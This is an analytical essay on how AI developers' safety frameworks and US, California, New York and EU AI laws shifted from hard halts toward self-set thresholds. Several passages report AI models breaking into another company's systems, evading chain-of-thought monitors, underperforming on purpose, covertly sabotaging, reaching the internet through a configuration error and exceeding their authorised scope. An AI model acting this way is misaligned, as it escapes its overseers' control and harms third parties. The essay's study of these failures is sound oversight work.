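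The word "specified" also weakens the halt, because OpenAI can satisfy that part of the rule by writing a standard as strict or as lenient as it chooses. It must still have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that this phrase would suit any dangerous ability and does not establish how much assurance is enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a stronger requirement. There were some grounds for this, because the company now required a Safeguards Report that lists each route to harm, the protection against it, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

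OpenAI acknowledged that this part of the framework was unfinished. In April 2025 it had no models rated Critical, and it said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

### Persuasion leaves the framework

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed a response from society as a whole. It said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

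The first reason is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, in which OpenAI defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest and called it a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz quotes this threshold and also rejects the second reason, because a problem that needs a response from society may still need one from the developer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is otherwise severe about the changes, but it accepts the removal and treats models that deceive as a greater concern than models that change people's opinions. Neither argument shows that OpenAI found the persuasion standard impossible to meet. However, OpenAI had promised to stop developing any model with critical persuasive ability, and that promise no longer applied after April 2025.

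OpenAI also weakened its promise of independent audits. According to the same critique, the new wording is more honest because OpenAI had ignored the old promise.

### The competitor clause

OpenAI added a competitor clause in the same revision, six months after Anthropic had widened its own. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must meet four conditions:

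- It rigorously confirms that the rival has done this.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. This slightly overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards.

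OpenAI based the clause on the marginal-risk argument without separating misuse from harm a model might cause on its own initiative. The argument works best for misuse by criminals who could get the same help elsewhere. It works much less well for the second case, because a rival's badly controlled model does not make OpenAI's any safer.

OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but it sets only a relative standard. If a rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be more careful than the rival. The main restraint would then be the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* nevertheless gives the clause qualified approval. It expresses no trust that OpenAI would stay ahead of the rival, but it values the promise to disclose an adjustment and suggests that the clause might make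 it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

A rival's conduct can also affect the decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI attached none of the four conditions to this step, so a careless rival could make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI having to announce anything publicly.

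### Astra reaches the Critical level

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra, a different model then in development, was not involved. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of evaluations it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. It tightened its security requirements, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused only the internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements.

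Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause covered the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run, and many Astra workloads were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. The company restarted the large run on 28 August.

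OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to build a working attack that could run commands on the computer itself when a single file was opened in the browser. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and at first limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

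The April 2025 version governed this decision. In both August and September, OpenAI repeated that version's definition of Critical almost word for word, and justified the release by stating that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It did not invoke the competitor clause.

Whether OpenAI obeyed its own halt rule depends on when the rule took effect. OpenAI could argue that it applied only from the formal rating on 1 September, by which time the company had safeguards in place. But OpenAI had known for 25 days that the model might be Critical and had continued some of the work. The framework also calls for additional safeguards during the development of models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped development on 7 August until a Critical standard existed, unless the security requirements it announced that day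 already were one. OpenAI did not call them a Critical standard. It first set out "safeguards required for critical capabilities" on 1 September, in the post that rated the model and declared it safe enough to release.

OpenAI therefore defined most of its Critical standard after the evidence had arrived, when a team that wanted to release the model already knew which safeguards it could provide. This does not prove that the standard was too low, but nobody can compare it with an earlier one because OpenAI had left that part of the framework blank. The company also had little warning. In its 2023 example, it assumed a forecast six months ahead, which would have left time to write the standard before anyone knew what Astra could do.

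### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

The standard requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing new attacks on hardened systems, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI did not specify an acceptable failure rate for either requirement.

In OpenAI's published jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters and monitoring back up the model's own refusals, so the remaining 8.5 percent is not the share of attacks that would succeed. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack. It gave the models very hard tasks and the chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to break in during 56 percent of these tests, while Astra never did. But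 most of this evidence compares Astra with Sol, and Astra could behave better than Sol and still be more dangerous because it is a more capable hacker.

OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

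In 2025, OpenAI said it might respond to models that can undermine their safeguards by requiring a safety argument that holds up despite this ability. For Astra, the company argued that the worrying results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol. This is a reasonable argument about how likely trouble is, but monitoring is supposed to protect people if the model behaves badly, and OpenAI was relying on the model's good behaviour to excuse a weakness in the monitoring.

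### A rewrite without a new text

OpenAI had promised only to "evolve" the framework, but the press treated the August announcement as a rewrite of its safety rules, as Constantin (2026) did in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had already changed its working practices. Monitoring, which had previously left out some training and testing in which models used tools, now had to cover all such work by models at least as capable as Sol. It used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored activity. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

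On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI now requires an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, and a central system can stop a model within 35 seconds.

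These rules are stricter than the ones OpenAI had in the spring, and some of them are expensive. But OpenAI put them in blog posts and internal procedures, which it can change more quietly than a framework with a version number and a change log. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists its safety posts from 7 October to 9 November, and none of them is a new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so in time for Astra. Despite its August promise, no update was visible more than two months after Astra's release.

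Outsiders have since gained some access. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the pledge. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

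California sued OpenAI on the same day. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The allegations are unproven, but a judge may now have to consider whether OpenAI's safeguards during development were adequate, a decision the framework leaves to the company's leadership.

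### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

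When OpenAI rated the first Astra, it named staying within authorised scope as a focus of its alignment work and reported that the model did so far more reliably than Sol. OpenAI therefore had a requirement and a way to test it before the new model's results came in. When the new model fell short, OpenAI kept the requirement and changed its release plans. By contrast, it had to write the Critical standard while it was deciding whether the first Astra met it.

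A halt under the framework would also have disrupted OpenAI's work more than shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did. It would have stopped further development of the company's best model until the company had written and met a new standard. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could still sell the earlier Astra and work on other models, and on 26 October it published safety documentation for one of them, GPT-6.1 Terra. It had also paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, but The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. OpenAI has not published the pass mark that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, so outsiders cannot check whether it was shelved because of a fixed standard or because managers simply judged it too risky to release.

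InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for common safety standards. Under their proposal, a company whose models were about to pass a set limit of ability would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI said that pausing work on its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI suggests that the first limit focus on whether people can still monitor the models; it had found Astra harder to monitor than Sol.

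## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 resembles a promise that it and 15 other companies had already made. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that the 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments. More companies signed later.

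### A limit that each company sets for itself

According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds beyond which the company considered a severe risk intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below those thresholds, with no exception for cases where its rivals continued development or deployment.

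This is an outcome duty, but its strictness depends on choices each company makes. The company sets its own threshold and decides what it measures, which may be a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the circumstances of deployment. The company also judges whether it has stayed below the threshold, and it may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

If a company's best safeguards leave a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, it would have to stop under a 1 percent threshold but could go ahead under a 3 percent one. The commitments don't favour either figure. A company can therefore always keep the promise, either by choosing a threshold it knows its safeguards will meet or by amending the threshold if it guesses wrong.

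The signatories did accept some limits on this freedom. They agreed to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, and to make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. They also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, so a company with a lax one would at least have to defend it in public.

The UK government announced in its press release that the companies would not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", but it did not say who decides what is sufficient. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed at the Seoul summit to work on shared thresholds, which could have taken that decision away from the companies. Nine months later, Meta observed in its first framework that different approaches to defining thresholds were still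 emerging.

### Three frameworks and their revisions

Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement in Seoul. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists revisions on 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. Meta's first framework dates from 3 February 2025, although the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates version 1.1 of that framework to 14 July. Meta replaced it on 7 April 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, issued versions on 20 August 2025, 31 December 2025 and 30 June 2026.

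| Developer | Early version | 2026 version | Rivals in the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: would "put on hold" development or deployment, or add protocols | April: releases a model only if the remaining risk is "acceptable" | Weak safeguards on comparable models can count in favour of release |
| Meta | 2025: "Stop development" at the critical level, "Do not release" at the high level | April: "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" | No competitor clause |
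| xAI | August 2025: "quantitative thresholds" that it "may utilize" | June: proceeds only if risks are "determined to be acceptable" | No competitor clause |

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), if a model set off early warning tests before safeguards were ready, the company "would" pause or take other steps, such as more precise testing, to ensure that no model reached a capability threshold without suitable security. Under *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), its response "may involve" a pause. The rules for accepting risk in version 3.1, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), do not mention a pause. They list the company's conditions for considering a risk acceptable, so a model that fails them should presumably go no further. But for models that people could misuse, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before external release,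 not for internal use or further development.

The security requirement covers development, but the company can satisfy it by reaching the recommended level, by deciding that its existing security is adequate because it matches that of comparable models, or by deciding that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

In 2024, Google DeepMind did not make its duties depend on what rivals did. Since February 2025 it has argued that its security recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". It recommends security around SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic took a similar position a year later. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework adds that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely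 low". The framework applies this argument to misuse but does not include it in the factors listed for models that might escape human control or accelerate AI research. OpenAI's competitor clause does not make this distinction.

Google DeepMind also tightened parts of the framework in 2026. It raised the recommended security for dangerous biological and cyber abilities to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and began tracking some risks at lower levels of ability. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement overall, but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

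Meta's revision is harder to classify. In its first framework, Meta (2025) rated a model critical if an attack "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival had released an equally capable model, attackers could have used that one, and Meta's would not have met the definition. Meta's duty to stop therefore depended on what rivals had released, even though the framework had no competitor clause. Under the 2026 version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model can be critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to an attack, a definition that is much easier to meet.

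Meta's new rule for models that cross the threshold is close to the old one in practice, though "Develop with Mitigations" sounds weaker than "Stop". Under the old rule, Meta would have paused until it found adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it will continue only if tested safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. The new framework's summary table is looser and allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Both versions also limit the security of critical models to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so Meta can cite expense as a reason for doing less. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the new framework "more rigorous" and did not mention the change from "Stop", which Meta recorded in the framework's change log.

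Meta gives a rare example of a numerical threshold. On a test of dangerous biology questions, it requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent when testers use typical methods to get around safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60 percent of the questions in the harder test and still pass. Meta, which sets these thresholds itself, describes them as illustrative, also considers other evidence, and may raise them for more capable models.

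xAI has moved away from numbers. In August 2025, xAI (2025) introduced its framework as an outline of quantitative thresholds, and in the December version, which it wrote to comply with a new Californian law, xAI (2025) still used the phrase. The phrase is gone from the June 2026 framework, in which xAI (2026) refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no figures for them. Its condition is broad, since xAI promises not to develop, sell or use a model unless the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it may restrict features to trusted users, add controls or assess the risks again. Outsiders cannot tell what level of risk would make xAI stop.

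### Marginal risk with five developers

If five developers each impose an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.90 percent. If one developer stops, the other four still impose a risk of 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.94 percent. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore about 0.96 of a percentage point, so each can truthfully claim that it adds less than one point.

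This calculation hardly excuses the developer. If it were the only company, it would impose a risk of 1 percent, and four rivals reduce its contribution only to 0.96 percentage points. Anyone who would find 1 percent unacceptable from a single company should find 0.96 nearly as bad from one of five.

The total can also grow quickly if all five use the argument. Suppose each can save money by dropping safeguards, but doing so raises its own risk from 1 to 3 percent. The first developer to do so raises the total from 4.9 to 6.8 percent. The others follow, each adding slightly less than the one before, and the total reaches 14.1 percent. That is nearly triple the original total, though each developer added less than two points. If all five had instead improved their safeguards and halved their own risks, the total would have fallen to 2.5 percent.

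The argument is much stronger when the risks overlap. Imagine a criminal group that needs an AI model to build a weapon, can use any of the five developers' models, and has a 1 percent chance of success. The total risk is now 1 percent. If one developer blocks the group, it switches to another model and the risk stays the same, so each developer's marginal risk is zero. But the five developers together are responsible for the whole risk, because the group could not build the weapon without at least one of their models. They can remove the risk only if all five block the group.

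Similarly, a thief who wants a model with a certain ability can steal the weights from the least protected company that has one. Google DeepMind's argument that security works only if the whole field adopts it therefore has merit. But if every company waits for the others, none will improve its security. An agreement or law that binds all five companies would solve this problem, and a company that believes the argument has reason to support one.

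One developer's restraint can increase the total risk. If one of the five developers in the earlier example stops, and its customers and researchers move to the other four, the risk from each of those four may rise. An increase from 1 percent to 1.3 percent each would raise the total, assuming the risks are independent, from 4.9 percent to 5.1 percent. The total rises whenever the risk from each remaining developer exceeds about 1.25 percent. Anthropic made a similar argument when it withdrew its promise to pause and made its remaining commitments to delay depend on what competitors do. The argument can be sound, but it depends on how rivals would react, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive to assume the worst about them.

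### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk also depends on what the developer compares its model with. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that safety frameworks are especially useful for risks where a model adds something beyond existing tools, which it calls "heightened marginal risk". This comparison makes sense if the existing tools are textbooks and search engines, because a model that only repeats them adds little danger, but if they include other companies' AI models, the baseline rises with every release.

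Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening without AI, and each new model raises that chance by half a percentage point. After six models the chance is 4 percent, which is three points higher than without AI but only half a point higher than after the fifth model. A company that would never accept a three-point increase, but would accept a half-point one, could approve all six models in turn by comparing each only with the one before it.

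Google DeepMind uses both baselines. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold for misuse, it compares the model with a world without generative AI. To decide whether the safeguards are good enough, it may compare the model with others already available to the public. A rival's careless release can therefore reduce the safeguards that Google thinks its model needs, but it doesn't affect whether the model has reached the threshold.

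Meta's 2025 framework considered only catastrophes that people could not already cause with "existing tools and resources", which could include a rival's model. The 2026 version added the words "but without access to general-purpose AI", so a catastrophe stays within the framework even if other AI models already make it possible. This closes an important gap, but Meta's description of its experiments may reopen it. Meta measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing them with a control group that has only existing resources, which include "existing AI models". If the control group does well with a rival's model, Meta's model will appear to add little. A second control group without any AI would show how much the choice of baseline affected the result.

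## AI laws: from preventing harm to publishing a plan

A company can always meet a safety threshold it sets itself, and companies that wait for one another to improve may never do so. A law can address both problems because companies cannot amend it and it binds every developer at once. The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster, but neither prohibition is in force. California requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and a similar requirement takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027.

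### From assurance to care

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

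In an early draft of the bill, a developer could escape most duties by "reasonably exclud[ing] the possibility" that its model had hazardous capabilities. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that legislators softened this test, requiring only that the developer "provide reasonable assurance". But the developer still had to make the judgement before training the model. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", since a company cannot test a model that does not exist yet.

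This complaint was justified, and legislators addressed it without lowering the standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed abolishing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks. The draft also told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which arguably meant only that they should try not to. The committee replaced this with a prohibition.

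The committee also noticed a problem with the bill's baseline, which excluded harms that people could cause with publicly available information, even if that information came from another advanced AI system. The final text excluded only information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than a covered model, so a developer could not point to a rival's frontier model as proof that the danger already existed.

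After the June changes, developers still needed a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic (2024) opposed this requirement in a letter of 23 July, arguing that best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research and that the state could easily be wrong about what worked. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied it to a product. It also considered it impractical to specify every test before a training run that might last several months.

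Anthropic asked the state to require companies to publish a safety protocol but let them decide what it said. Before any harm occurred, the state would act only if a company had no protocol, broke or lied about the one it had, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a protocol that fell short of best practice contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

Wiener amended the bill in August and said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care" throughout, and the bill now required developers to record their tests before release instead of specifying them before training. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin explains that the first change was made because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. Calvin then worked for the Center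 for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so a sponsor was accepting that the earlier wording might ask for too much. He would later criticise Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy in 2026.

Replacing assurance with care shifts the test from what the developer knows about the model to how the developer behaves. American judges often explain reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of $50 million, and a developer that leaves it out has probably been careless. A company can meet this standard without proving that its model is safe. Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that under the new wording "No one ever has to 'prove' anything".

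The August amendments kept the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. This ban was the bill's clearest outcome duty because it required more than careful safeguards. Suppose a developer has installed every safeguard that a reasonable company would, and a 2 percent chance of mass casualties remains. The state could still argue that this risk is unreasonable and that the release is illegal.

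The standard of care shared one weakness with the competitor clauses. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of other developers with similarly powerful models. If the whole industry had weak protocols, each company's would look comparable. But this was only one of four factors in the bill, and none of them was conclusive.

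### The veto

In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". It was not certain of this, and it still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. But it judged that the bill, which still included the bar on release, "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". Anthropic had an interest in appearing responsible, but it would also have to comply if the bill became law, and it was among the few companies that knew what compliance would involve.

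Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risk. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. These reasons had little to do with whether developers could comply.

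His first objection would support a wider law at least as well as a weaker one. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He also called for rules grounded in evidence about how AI systems develop, which may have implied doubts about the duties themselves, but he did not claim in his message that nobody could meet them.

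### California's plan-based law

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also by Wiener. Two of the three sponsors named in an analysis by the California Legislature (2025) had also sponsored SB 1047. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally.

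The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

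No provision specifies how safe a model must be. A company's framework must describe how it sets thresholds and decides on releases, but the company makes both choices. xAI, for example, could satisfy the condition in its June 2026 framework by determining that a model's risks were acceptable.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable if they are in the framework it publishes under the law. A developer that promises there to halt at a certain level of danger and then continues breaks the law, unless it first amends the promise and publishes the new text with a justification. The law gives companies some reason to promise less, since a vague plan is harder to violate than a precise one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of even the smallest company subject to the law.

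SB 53 closely resembles part of what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. The company writes its own plan, and the state enforces honesty about the plan and adherence to it. The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents also matches Anthropic's request; SB 1047 had allowed 72 hours. SB 53 includes most of the transparency Anthropic wanted, but it lacks a clause Anthropic had considered important, which would have tied a company's liability for a catastrophe to the quality of its plan. In its August letter, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval.

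In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 quoted a warning that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Published frameworks and incident reports could supply some of that evidence, which was an argument for starting with disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that supporters saw the law as a critical first step, although the law does not commit the state to further steps.

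### New York drops its bar on release

When New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, the bill still restricted the release of models. According to the National Law Review, a large developer could not release a frontier model under that version if the release posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

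Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature would later amend it, a common arrangement in New York. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law removes both the prohibition and the requirement for a yearly independent audit. Large developers must instead publish a safety framework, as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* adds that enforcement will not begin until January 2027, to give developers more time to prepare. Because the amendments remove the prohibition before enforcement begins, it will never apply to a release.

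| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on release | Yes, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm exists | None | Yes, if release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | Every year | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

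Under SB 1047, penalties for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The August amendments limited these penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Governor Hochul made the change in New York, and the reason given was consistency. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes her amendments as aligning the act more closely with California's. Consistency has some value, because companies working under two similar laws spend less on lawyers and may spend more on safety. But it does not explain why New York had to adopt the weaker standard, or why it could not keep a bar on release alongside a framework modelled on California's, since a developer that obeyed the bar would not have violated any part of SB 53.

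Federal pressure may also have played a part. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that a recent White House order had sought to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. A state that expected to defend its law might want other states on its side, though this is a guess about Hochul's motives.

New York went further than California in one respect. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could make the plans more informative. A new prohibition on releasing models would be a much larger step and would probably require the legislature to act.

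### A later date in Europe

The European Union kept most of its duties for high-risk AI but postponed them. Its AI Act of 2024 requires measures such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, which include software used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The National Law Review reported that month, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the duties will now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

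The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards were late. The AI Act sets out its requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies were supposed to translate them into detailed specifications. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the law requires and persuade the authorities that it is right. The missing standards therefore made compliance slower, more expensive and less certain, but not impossible.

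The Commission's original proposal suggests that this was more than a pretext. It would have started the duties a fixed period after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators preferred certainty and made those dates fixed, so the duties will now start then whether the standards are ready early or late.

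The missing standards only partly explain the postponement. Some member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, and the Commission presented the postponement as part of a broader effort to reduce the cost of its digital rules. The lack of standards justified some postponement, but the exact length was a political choice. The case has limited relevance to frontier developers, because the act regulates the most powerful general-purpose models under separate provisions.

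### Voluntary oversight in Washington

The American federal government has relied mainly on requests. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant, Craig McDonogh, as saying that Trump delayed signing the 90-day version after objections from industry figures, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI.

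A month is little time for a difficult evaluation. METR's review of automated research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, although it covered the company's whole research programme rather than a single model before release. The public also could not see how the government planned to use the month. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates asked Trump in a letter to publish the voluntary framework that supported the order. If the framework stays confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether officials later relax it.

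Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

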